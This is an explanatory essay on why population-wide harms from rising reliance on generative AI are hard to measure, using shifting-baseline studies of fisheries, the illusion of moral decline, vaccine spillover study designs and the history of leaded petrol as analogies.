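# Detecting harmful norm drift when everyone's reliance on AI rises together

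## Why a harm that reaches everyone is hard to detect

Norm drift is a change over time in what most people do, can do or regard as normal. People did less mental arithmetic once pocket calculators became cheap, and they stopped memorising telephone numbers once phones could store them. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code or images on request, may be causing drift on a larger scale, because schools, hospitals and offices have all adopted it within the same few years. If every student, doctor and office worker relies on AI a little more each year, it may be hard to tell whether they have lost anything by it.

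Researchers can study a new drug by comparing people who take it with people who don't. Studying AI this way requires a group of people it has not affected, and that group is shrinking fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts the share of US adults who use chatbots at 49% in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 65% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in the past week. The two figures differ, probably because the surveys asked about slightly different things, but by either one, people who use no AI no longer represent the population at large.

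### Drift and harm

Norm drift is not always harmful. People who pick up words a chatbot uses often have changed, but it is debatable whether anyone is worse off. We need a baseline to measure the change against before we can call it harmful, and philosophers who write about harm have two main candidates.

The simplest baseline is the past. On this standard, something harms people if it leaves them worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, grants it one advantage, that it needs no guess about what would otherwise have happened. But suppose a doctor treats a patient whose disease is getting worse, and the treatment only slows the decline. The patient is worse off than before, so the standard counts the treatment as a harm, even though the disease did the damage. Immerman draws the lesson that a good baseline holds external factors constant.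 Judging the effect of AI from a trend can lead to the same mistake. If a country's reading scores had been falling for ten years before chatbots arrived, a further fall would not by itself show that chatbots did harm, since they might even have slowed it. Rising scores would not rule out harm either, since they might have risen faster without chatbots.

Under the more popular standard, an exposure harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) formalizes this by measuring harm against a specified default action, which need not be doing nothing. For AI, the result depends heavily on the choice of default. If a pupil uses a chatbot to write an essay, the chatbot looks harmful if the pupil would otherwise have written the essay alone, but fairly harmless if they would have copied it from a friend or handed in nothing. Immerman discusses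 an extreme case, a man who chokes someone but would have dismembered them if he had not had anger management training. Measured against the dismemberment, the choking is no harm. Immerman concludes that a baseline also has to be neutral, because almost anything can be excused by comparison with a bad enough one.

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends comparing people with their own past to test whether they are in a harmed state, which Unruh separates from the question of who or what harmed them. Unruh concedes that this comparison cannot settle the case of a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh therefore counts people as harmed if they have lost well-being or if they are simply badly off. Children who learn to write with a chatbot at hand are in a similar position to the patient. They may never get good at writing unaided, and their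 own past will not reveal this because they will not have gotten worse.

Norm drift is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. The harm has to be judged by a standard other than the current norm, because the current norm has drifted too.

### Where a common shift hides

People's memories are a poor record of slow change. Ecologists, who noticed this problem in fish stocks, call it a shifting baseline. The reference point moves with the thing it should measure, so loss looks normal. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) predicts a similar effect from chatbots. In one example, a chatbot makes one family member surer of some political claims, and the rest of the family, including those who never use AI, come to accept a lower standard of checking. The paper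 offers this as a conjecture, without measurements. People do seem to notice part of the change while they can still remember working another way. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of those who used large language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers. People who have never worked without these models have no earlier way of working to compare with.

Comparing users with non-users avoids the problem of bad memory, but it measures only the difference between the two groups, so it misses any decline they share. The groups also differ for reasons other than AI use. Pew Research Center found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over, so a raw comparison of users with non-users is partly a comparison of younger people with older ones.

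Some measures also hide a shift that everyone shares. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile or an IQ, shows where a person stands among current test-takers. Publishers of intelligence tests periodically reset the average to 100, and a teacher who grades on a curve does much the same every term. If everyone gets worse together, the ranks don't change. A rise or fall across the whole population shows up only on a fixed-scale score, which keeps the same questions or the same difficulty over the years.

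### An invented example

The numbers here are invented and describe no real test. Take a test on which the average is 100 before anyone uses AI. Suppose that using AI costs a person 6 points, say through lost practice. Suppose also that AI use has a spillover, an effect of some people's use on others, including non-users. Teachers set easier work, perhaps, or colleagues stop picking holes in each other's arguments. When everyone around a person uses AI, this costs that person another 4 points, whether or not they use it themselves, and when only some do, the cost shrinks in proportion. In words:

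score = common trend + effect of own use + effect of the share using

With these numbers, the score is 100 − 6*u* − 4*s*, where *u* is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and *s* is the share of people who use AI.

| Share using AI | Non-users score | Users score | Average | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 50% | 98 | 92 | 95 | 6 |
| 80% | 96.8 | 90.8 | 92 | 6 |
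| 100% | – | 90 | 90 | – |

At 80% adoption, the average score has fallen by 8 points. A researcher who compares users with non-users finds a gap of 6 points and multiplies it by the 80% who use AI, which accounts for 4.8 of the 8. Everyone, including non-users, lost the other 3.2 points, so the comparison misses them. At 100% adoption, the loss is largest, at 10 points, but no non-users are left to compare with. Percentile ranks haven't changed either, because everyone's score has dropped by the same amount.

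Resetting the test during adoption can make a loss of ability look like a gain. If the publisher sets the average back to 100 when adoption is at 80%, everyone's score goes up by 8, so users score 98.8 and non-users 104.8. The non-users appear to have gained 4.8 points, though they have lost 3.2 points of real ability.

Subtracting a non-user's score from a user's on the same day cancels the common trend and the effect of the share using AI, because both scores contain them, and leaves only the 6 points. Following the whole population over time keeps the effect of the share but also includes the trend. If better schooling had meanwhile added 5 points to everyone's score, the average at full adoption would be 95, hiding half of the loss. If something unrelated had taken 5 points away, the average would be 85, and the whole 15-point drop would look like an effect of AI.

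Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (Ablay, Xu and Wang, 2026) deals with it in studies of how firms react to a change in monetary policy. Such studies usually include a separate term for each date, which absorbs the part of the reaction that all firms share. Researchers can then estimate how much more one kind of firm reacted than another, but not how much either reacted in total. Adding firms to the sample doesn't solve this, because the policy shock still happens only once per period. Similarly, expanding a survey of AI users from a thousand people to a million would not reveal the part of an effect that all users share.

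Researchers who study vaccines have a way out, and they have had a long time to find it. Ronald Ross wrote in 1916 about what he called dependent happenings, events such as infections whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. One person's vaccination protects the neighbours, so comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people in one town understates what vaccination does. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, describes the remedy, which is to bring in a second population where nobody has had the vaccine. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives the resulting quantities as formulas in which the share vaccinated is a variable. They carry over directly to the invented test, with town A at 80% adoption and town B at zero:

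| Effect | Comparison | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | non-users in A with users in A | 6 |
| Indirect | non-users in B with non-users in A | 3.2 |
| Total | non-users in B with users in A | 9.2 |
| Overall | everyone in B with everyone in A | 8 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. A government would want to know the overall effect, which no study confined to town A can measure. In practice, two towns are too few because they will also differ for reasons unrelated to the vaccine or AI, and Halloran asks for several populations. Where towns started from different levels, researchers can compare how much each one changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

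### Exposure without use

All of this depends on finding a town B, and *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that one will be hard to find. It borrows a distinction from air pollution research between the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air and the dose a particular person takes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own direct use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure is the effect of AI on a person through institutions, other people and the information around them, whether or not they use it. The paper gives the example of a patient who uses no AI but whose doctor relies on algorithmic diagnostic tools. The same patient may have an insurer that settles claims by algorithm, or wait in an emergency department where patients are prioritized by software. A study that treats non-users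 as unexposed therefore puts exposed people in its comparison group.

*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026. The share who saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% a year earlier, though Eddy notes that people may simply be noticing them more. Only 4% said they never saw one, and another 4% did not use search engines. In February, 51% of adults had told Pew that they did not use chatbots. If that share still held in August, at least a quarter of all adults did not use chatbots but saw AI summaries in their search results.

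Parikh and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear. Someone scrolling through a health feed arranged by an algorithm chooses to read it but is also subject to the arrangement, and much the same is true of someone reading a search summary. They also warn that comparing AI to pollution can make it look inherently toxic, when it may help, harm or do both. The 4 points in the invented example could instead be a gain, if AI made everyone's teachers better, and a comparison between people would miss that just as completely.

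Pollution varies from city to city, but ambient exposure to AI often doesn't, because one update to a model can reach millions of people wherever they live. The equation also simplifies by tying the spillover to the share of individuals who use AI. A hospital can use software for triage even when few of its patients have ever used a chatbot. Any such effect that reaches users and non-users equally cancels out when the two groups are compared, as the 4 points did.

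### When the non-users run out

Saturation is the point at which too few non-users remain for researchers to compare with users. The comparison can become unreliable well before that. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). For each task that a developer submitted, chance decided whether they could use AI. METR judged the result, from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, to be an unreliable signal. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

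METR was measuring a benefit, and it thinks the missing developers and tasks made the speed-up look smaller than it was. A study of lost skill would face the same refusals, and the consequences could be worse, because the people least willing to put AI aside for an afternoon may be the ones whose ability to do the task without it has declined most.

Researchers also know least about the people with the most to lose. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), studies have measured productivity gains among workers who already have their skills, but not outcomes for people still acquiring theirs. The paper sets out in advance what would count as evidence of harm. People who leave both the writing and the checking to AI would have to remember less and apply less of what they learned to new tasks when they work unaided, with bigger losses among those who delegate more.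 The pattern would also have to survive controls for who chooses to delegate, repeat at other sites and hold up in an experiment. Even a study that met this demanding standard would find only the effect of people's own use, which is the 6 points in the invented example. Measuring the 4 points would require comparing places or periods with different shares of users.

Researchers may have limited time to make them. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population whose members copy their more successful peers, gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. In the model, widespread adoption can become hard to reverse, because people who have lost the skill do badly when they go back to working without AI. Even a temporary boost to AI's advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave the population relying on AI after the boost ends.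 These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has yet shown that a real workforce behaves this way.

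## Fish stocks and the forgotten baseline

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named the shifting baseline syndrome in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural state and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and takes that smaller stock as natural. Suppose a stock shrinks by 30% during each scientist's career. After three careers about two-thirds of the fish are gone, but no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30%.

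Ecologists now apply the idea to anyone who judges what is normal. In a 2018 review, Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston attribute shifted baselines to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. They expect people with shifted baselines to tolerate further damage more easily.

### Old and young fishers

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured this effect in 2005 by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had declined steeply over about 60 years. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

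These answers could mislead. Old fishers have had more days at sea from which to pick a best one, and some may exaggerate how good things were when they were young. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore set two conditions for diagnosing a shifting baseline. The environment must really have changed, and researchers must be able to check people's perceptions against data on that change. If both conditions hold and older and younger people perceive the change differently, the syndrome is a plausible explanation. The Gulf grouper meets the first condition. According to *Gulf Grouper*, a page from the US agency NOAA Fisheries, the species made up about 45% of the small-scale catch in the Gulf of California in 1960 and is now rare and endangered.

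Older and younger fishers elsewhere differ in the same way. In interviews for *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of older beach-net fishers recognised one shark species as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

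Papworth and colleagues also distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now. Interviewing older people can help recover a baseline lost to generational amnesia, but personal amnesia affects the witnesses themselves.

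Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, looked for generational and personal amnesia in the British public's beliefs about ten bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), they found mostly generational amnesia. A few participants showed personal amnesia, as they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. Older participants were more likely to know that house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, and to support protecting them.

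The evidence is mixed. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* describes a study in which experience had no significant effect on how abundant people thought each species was, now or in the past. Its statistical analysis suggested that a larger sample might detect an effect, but one too small to matter much in practice. Together, the studies suggest that generational forgetting is likely where a loss is large and people deal with it daily, as fishers do, but they give less reason to expect it everywhere.

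### Photographs from Key West

In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) used photographs rather than people's memories to measure past catches. For decades, passengers on large day-trip boats in Key West, Florida, had posed beside the biggest fish of the day, which the crew hung on a display board at the dock. A professional photographer, Charles Anderson, took the pictures from 1956 to 1985, and a local archive kept them. The boards had stayed the same size, so McClenachan could use them to measure each fish, then estimate its weight from its length and species. McClenachan took comparable photographs of the same two boat companies' catches in 2007, and the full sample was 1,275 fish.

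| Period | Fish measured | Average length | Large groupers (*Epinephelus*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm | 110 |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm | 44 |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm | 0 |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm | 6 |

The average weight of the trophies fell 88%, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. By 2007, 72% of them were small snappers. Fishing bans on two of the largest groupers explain some of the change, but the decline remained significant when McClenachan left out protected species.

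The average length barely changed between the first two periods, although the number of large groupers fell by more than half. Other big fish, such as jacks and permits, had taken their place on the boards. An average can hold steady while one part of what it measures is disappearing. An average exam mark, for example, could stay the same if pupils lost the ability to build an argument but made fewer spelling mistakes.

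Trip prices didn't reflect the decline either. After adjustment for inflation, they stayed between $40 and $48 per person throughout, and passenger numbers didn't fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among customers, which is plausible, though they may also have been paying for a day at sea and cared little about the size of the fish. Either way, the market for fishing trips stayed strong while the reef was badly damaged. Rising sales of AI tools or high user satisfaction would be equally poor evidence about skill.

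Conventional fisheries data for these reefs begin only in 1979. An earlier analysis of data from 1979 to 1996 found several stocks at a constant low level, which could easily be mistaken for stability. According to Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser, managers did make that mistake and thought the reefs of the 1980s were pristine (quoted in Aguilera 2009).

The photographs show only the largest fish of each day, so they can't show how many fish lived on the reef. McClenachan could only roughly date the pictures from 1965 to 1985, using the name of the boat in them. The reefs were no longer pristine by the 1950s, because commercial crews had fished large groupers since at least the 1880s and sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. It's also impossible to tell from the photographs how much of the damage was done by day-trippers and how much by commercial boats.

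### A decline that may not have happened

People can also remember a better past that never existed. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 questions that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents reported a decline, and the share who did so was about the same in 2019 as in 1949. Surveys in 59 other countries had similar results.

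If morals had been getting worse for 70 years, people's descriptions of those around them should have got worse too. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before. They found 107, which 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

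They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than good ones. This would explain why the supposed decline starts at about the time a person is born. In one of their studies, 387 people rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 5.13 for the year the respondent was born and 5.14 for 20 years before that. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* describes a replication of this study in which all four findings held.

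The repeated surveys are weaker evidence than the polls about perceived decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that if people in Los Angeles called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, traffic could still have increased, because the meaning of "heavy" could have changed too. They respond that most of the 107 questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning is unlikely to drift.

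The critical blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, from Astral Codex Ten, argues that specific questions can drift too. The only series that began in the 1960s asked whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where respondents would be afraid to walk alone at night. About a third said yes then, and about a third say yes now, although the violent crime rate is roughly two and a half times as high. Many people moved to safer suburbs in between. Most of the other series cover only about 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a period to show a slow decline.

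The same post notes that the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over 50 years, and that Mastroianni and Gilbert's method still classed the change as negligible. Yes-or-no answers that average 37.5% have a variance of about 0.234, nearly all of it between people in the same year. A steady fall of 15 points adds a variance between years of only 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The year therefore explains about 0.8% of the total, even though about one person in seven has changed their answer. "Variance explained" compares a change over time with the differences between individuals, so it makes a shift that everyone shares look tiny. A study of AI and skill that used this measure could dismiss a large loss.

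Mastroianni and Gilbert probably show that belief in moral decline is a poor guide to whether morality is declining, since people in every decade have held that belief to about the same degree. Their case that morality held steady is weaker. The post offers another explanation for the belief, that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. If so, people may be right that behaviour has moved away from those standards, even if it is no worse by any other standard.

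Neither calm nor alarm about AI, then, is evidence by itself. If teachers feel that students can no longer write, students may have lost the skill, or teachers may be reacting to bad news and remembering earlier classes too kindly. If nobody feels anything is wrong, the baseline may have moved. The people in Rainie and Anderson's poll who felt they were growing too dependent may be right, but their answers don't prove it. People can misjudge AI's effect on their work even over short periods. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

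Experiments are a better guide to how AI affects individuals. Liu (2026) reports in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that, in trials with 1,222 people, participants did worse unaided after getting help from AI. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI making us stupid?* that handing thinking over to AI can slow the learning of skills and erode existing ones, depending on how people use it, though basic mental abilities may be more resilient.

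So far, work that applies the shifting baseline to AI is mostly conjecture. Besides Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' example of the family, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that AI may raise expectations of how fast and how much people should work, until a helpful tool becomes a necessity. If so, a worker who did a normal day's work without AI would look slow, and an employer might not remember that the same output was once acceptable. The paper also warns that relying on AI to cover a skill gap can create a false sense of competence, which would make self-reports even less reliable.

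### Records from before the change

McClenachan had a record that the fishers' employers and customers lacked, made before the loss by someone with no stake in the later argument. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) went further back, using travellers' reports from the 16th to the 19th century to reconstruct the Gulf of California's marine life. In *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, published by the conservation group Oceana, Pauly complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss such material as anecdote. Papworth's team is more cautious about memory and advises, in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

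Geochemists have found baselines for lead in pre-industrial samples, and linguists have counted words in text archives from before and after ChatGPT. The equivalent for human skill would be work that people produced before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

Exam scripts are probably the closest match to the Key West photographs, because pupils wrote them under supervision, in a fixed time and on a known date. Examiners' standards may have changed, which limits the use of the old marks, but examiners could mark a shuffled pile of old and new scripts without knowing the year of each. Schools would also need to set the old paper again under the old conditions, as McClenachan photographed new catches on the same boards. Today's pupils will have prepared for a different syllabus, so any fall in marks might partly reflect what schools now teach. Many exam boards also keep scripts only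 briefly, so few old ones may survive.

Essays that students wrote at home survive in larger numbers, in university collections and the databases of plagiarism checkers, but they are harder to use. An essay from 2019 shows what a student could do with a library, a search engine and perhaps a helpful friend, while one from 2026 may show what a chatbot can do. Comparing the two would measure the quality of what students hand in, which could improve while unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without AI, was falling. To measure unassisted performance, researchers would need new essays written under supervision, but the students who wrote the old essays would have had more time and more help.

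Recordings of people at work, such as programmers' screen captures or video tutorials, show things a finished essay doesn't, including how long someone struggled before giving up and what they checked. But few people made them, and those who did were probably more confident than average. Archives also tend to keep the best work, just as the dockside photographer took pictures of only the biggest fish. A fair comparison would have to select new work in the same way.

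A 2022 baseline is also already altered, much like the reefs of the 1950s. Students in 2022 had smartphones, search engines and spelling checkers, and many had recently missed months of school in the pandemic. AI would therefore not account for every difference between their work and the work of students today.

Institutions that have kept no past work can still start collecting work done under supervision and without AI now. Like the people who began monitoring Florida's reefs in 1979, they could detect later losses but not any that had already happened.

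## Leaded petrol: a harm found when almost everyone was exposed

McClenachan could measure what the Florida reefs had lost because a photographer had recorded the catch decades earlier. Researchers studying lead had no such record of the levels in people's blood. Fuel companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the time scientists seriously asked how this affected the general public, almost everyone in the industrial countries had lead in their bodies.

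### Why ordinary studies miss a universal cause

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, explained why a harm like this is so hard to find. Researchers usually look for the cause of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who don't, or people exposed to something with people who aren't. Both methods work only if exposure varies. Rose imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. People with and without lung cancer would smoke the same amount and differ only in how susceptible they were, so researchers using ordinary studies would attribute lung cancer to genes. Rose added that in one sense they would be right, since genes would determine which smokers fell ill.

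In a hypothetical town where everyone smokes, lung cancer kills 16% of people with a certain gene and 4% of people without it. In another where nobody smokes, it kills 0.8% and 0.2%. If half the people in each town have the gene, the overall death rates are 10% and 0.5%. A researcher studying only one of the towns would find that the gene quadruples the risk but could not detect the effect of smoking, which makes these deaths 20 times as common.

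Rose concluded that researchers had been confusing two questions, which Rose called the causes of cases (why one person gets a disease when their neighbour doesn't) and the causes of incidence (why a population has a high rate of it). In the invented towns, the gene explains the cases and smoking explains the rate. Rose's real example was blood pressure, which varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, probably for much the same, largely genetic reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. A study of civil servants alone could explain every difference between them and still not reveal why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Doctors were unlikely to notice the higher levels either, because laboratories based their "normal" range on the local population.

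The share of variation explained made the fall in Americans' trust look negligible, and it can also make a common cause of disease look minor. In a study of British civil servants described in Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the people who died of it were smokers.

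Rose's remedy was to compare populations with each other, or one population with itself over time. Marmot notes the usual objection, the ecological fallacy. A country with more smokers may have more lung cancer, but that doesn't prove that the smokers are the ones getting it. The case against lead eventually drew on evidence from both individuals and whole populations.

### Typical and natural lead

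For decades the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the petrol additive. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how Kehoe tested workers who handled the additive at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and compared them with workers there who didn't. Both groups had lead in their blood, and Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated the comparison group, he tested villagers outside Mexico City. He found lead in them too, but they had been exposed by cooking and eating from lead-glazed pottery.

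Clair Patterson, a Caltech geochemist, came to the subject by accident while using lead to work out the age of the earth. His samples kept containing more lead than theory predicted. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely typical of the time. He used "natural" only for the level before people contaminated their surroundings.

Patterson had no uncontaminated people to test, so he inferred the natural level from chemistry, using the proportions of lead and similar metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their environment. Caltech's *Lead*, an article from October 1965, gives his estimates of how much lead an adult absorbed each day:

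| Source | Natural (µg) | Typical in 1965 (µg) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |

City dwellers who didn't smoke therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson also had evidence of where the lead came from. The proportions of lead's isotopes depend on the ore it came from. They were the same in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote mountainside in northern California, but different in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

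The average American had about 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), roughly a third to a half of the 50 to 80 µg/dL at which doctors then recognised lead poisoning. Patterson thought this average might be 100 times the natural level. Kehoe replied that people had adapted to lead, and Patterson answered that a few thousand years was far too short for that. Patterson also measured lead more accurately because he worked in a sealed chamber with filtered air and purified water. Other laboratories had lead in their air and reagents, which raised every reading and blurred the differences between samples.

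Later work on ancient remains broadly supported Patterson. *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens* (1991), which he co-wrote, examined the bones and teeth of 23 Native Americans who lived 700 to 1,000 years ago. Buried bone absorbs lead from the soil, which hid the original level in every sample except tooth enamel from one coastal site. Even there, two-thirds of the lead had come from the soil. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that an adult naturally carried about 40 micrograms of lead. A typical modern American carried 40 milligrams, a thousand times as much. The estimate depends on a few teeth and a large correction, but even if the natural level was ten times higher, modern Americans would still have carried a hundred times as much.

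The natural level was above zero, however. *Impact of intermittent lead exposure on hominid brain evolution* (2025) reports signs of lead exposure in the fossil teeth of several human relatives across two million years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Were Exposed to Lead*, 73% of the 51 teeth showed these signs, and the lead probably came from soil, volcanic dust and water. The natural baseline for lead was therefore a low range that varied from place to place.

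Patterson could only argue that harm was likely, because lead levels higher than those of the past do not prove harm. Other researchers had to show the harm by studying people who all carried far more lead than their ancestors.

### The falling threshold

Officials meanwhile had to decide when a child's blood lead was high enough to worry about. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list the levels that US health authorities have used:

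| Threshold (µg/dL) | In use from | Term used |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1960 | – |
| 40 | 1970 | Undue absorption |
| 30 | 1975 | Undue absorption ("elevated" from 1978) |
| 25 | 1985 | Elevated |
| 10 | 1991 | Level of concern |
| 5 | 2012 | Reference value |
| 3.5 | 2021 | Reference value |

In the late 1970s, American children aged one to five had an average of 15.2 µg/dL of lead in their blood, half the level that then counted as elevated. The same average would have been a cause for concern by the 1991 standard and more than four times the limit by the 2021 standard. The standards fell because researchers had found harm at lower doses and laboratories had learned to measure smaller amounts.

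The two most recent figures are percentiles. In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, stopped basing the threshold on a judgement about harm and switched to the 97.5th percentile, the level that 2.5% of young children reach or exceed. The CDC uses this value to find the children who need help first, and states that it is not a health standard and that no safe level is known. *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers* (Peters, 2026) still uses 3.5 µg/dL as the US value.

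Like any norm-referenced score, though, a percentile doesn't show a harm that all children share. If officials had applied the same rule in the late 1970s, they would have set the reference value above the average of 15.2 µg/dL, and most children would have seemed fine. The CDC avoids this problem by also tracking the average in µg/dL, which fell to 0.83 for young children by 2011–2016.

### Children with more lead and children with less

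Herbert Needleman and colleagues published the best-known early study of children without symptoms in 1979. They collected milk teeth, which store lead as they grow, from young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the parents' IQ and the mother's education. Teachers who didn't know the lead results rated more than 2,000 children on traits such as distractibility, and the ratings got steadily worse as lead levels rose.

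The researchers later turned this into a cohort study by tracing 132 of the children they had first tested. Lanphear (2024), in a review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that after ten years the high-lead group had 7.4 times the odds of having dropped out of school and 5.8 times the odds of having a reading disability. The group was small, and the plausible range for the dropout figure ran from 1.4 to about 41, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

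Needleman's low-lead children also carried lead, so the 4.5-point difference between the groups left out the harm from the lead that both carried. Researchers can estimate that harm if they know how it grows with the dose and can extend the curve down to the natural level. Extending the curve is risky if it bends, and the curve for lead bends sharply. Lanphear describes a pooled analysis of seven cohorts in which children lost nine IQ points as blood lead rose from 1 to 30 µg/dL. They lost six of those points in the first 10 µg/dL of the rise and three in the remaining 19.

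A researcher in the 1970s who could study only children above 11 µg/dL would have seen scores fall by about 0.16 points for each extra microgram per decilitre. Assuming the same slope down to 1 µg/dL, the researcher would have estimated that a child at 30 µg/dL had lost about 4.6 points, roughly half the true figure. The children with the least lead were the most informative, but there were few of them in the 1970s. If most of the skill loss from AI also comes from the first bit of reliance, comparing moderate users with heavy users would underestimate the harm too.

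These comparisons are also confounded. Children with more lead often lived in older, poorly maintained housing, and poverty affects test scores too. Adjusting for the parents' IQ and education helps only as far as those measures capture the differences between families. The removal of lead from petrol gave researchers a better test.

### What happened when the lead went away

The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in 1973. Between 1976 and 1980, a national health survey took blood samples from a representative group of Americans. According to Lanphear, their average blood lead fell 40% in those four years, from 15 µg/dL to 9. In a 1983 analysis of the survey, Joseph Annest and colleagues found the fall in both sexes and in every age and racial group. They considered other explanations, such as laboratory error and changes in who took part, and concluded that the falling lead content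 of petrol was the most likely cause.

This is Rose's comparison of a population with itself over time, and it was strong evidence that much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. It is weaker evidence about health, because so much else changed in those years. High blood pressure, for example, fell from 32% of American adults in 1976–1980 to 20% in 1988–1992. Lanphear argues that falling lead contributed, since smoking, medicines and obesity did not account for the drop. That is plausible, but an unmeasured cause is hard to rule out with one country and one phase-out.

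Hans Grönqvist, Peter Nilsson and Per-Olof Robling dealt with this problem in a 2020 study of about 800,000 Swedish children. Sweden cut the lead in its petrol nationally, but some areas started with far more lead than others. The researchers measured local exposure from moss, which takes up lead from the air. They could then test whether children's later lives improved more from one birth cohort to the next where lead fell a lot than where it fell a little. This form of difference-in-differences needs no unexposed group, only groups whose exposure changed by different amounts.

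They found harm even at low levels of exposure, with larger effects on boys. Cutting exposure by as much as the American threshold was lowered, from 10 to 5 µg/dL, could raise adult earnings by about 4%. Much of the effect on crime and education came through non-cognitive skills, such as persistence and emotional stability, which an IQ test would not have measured.

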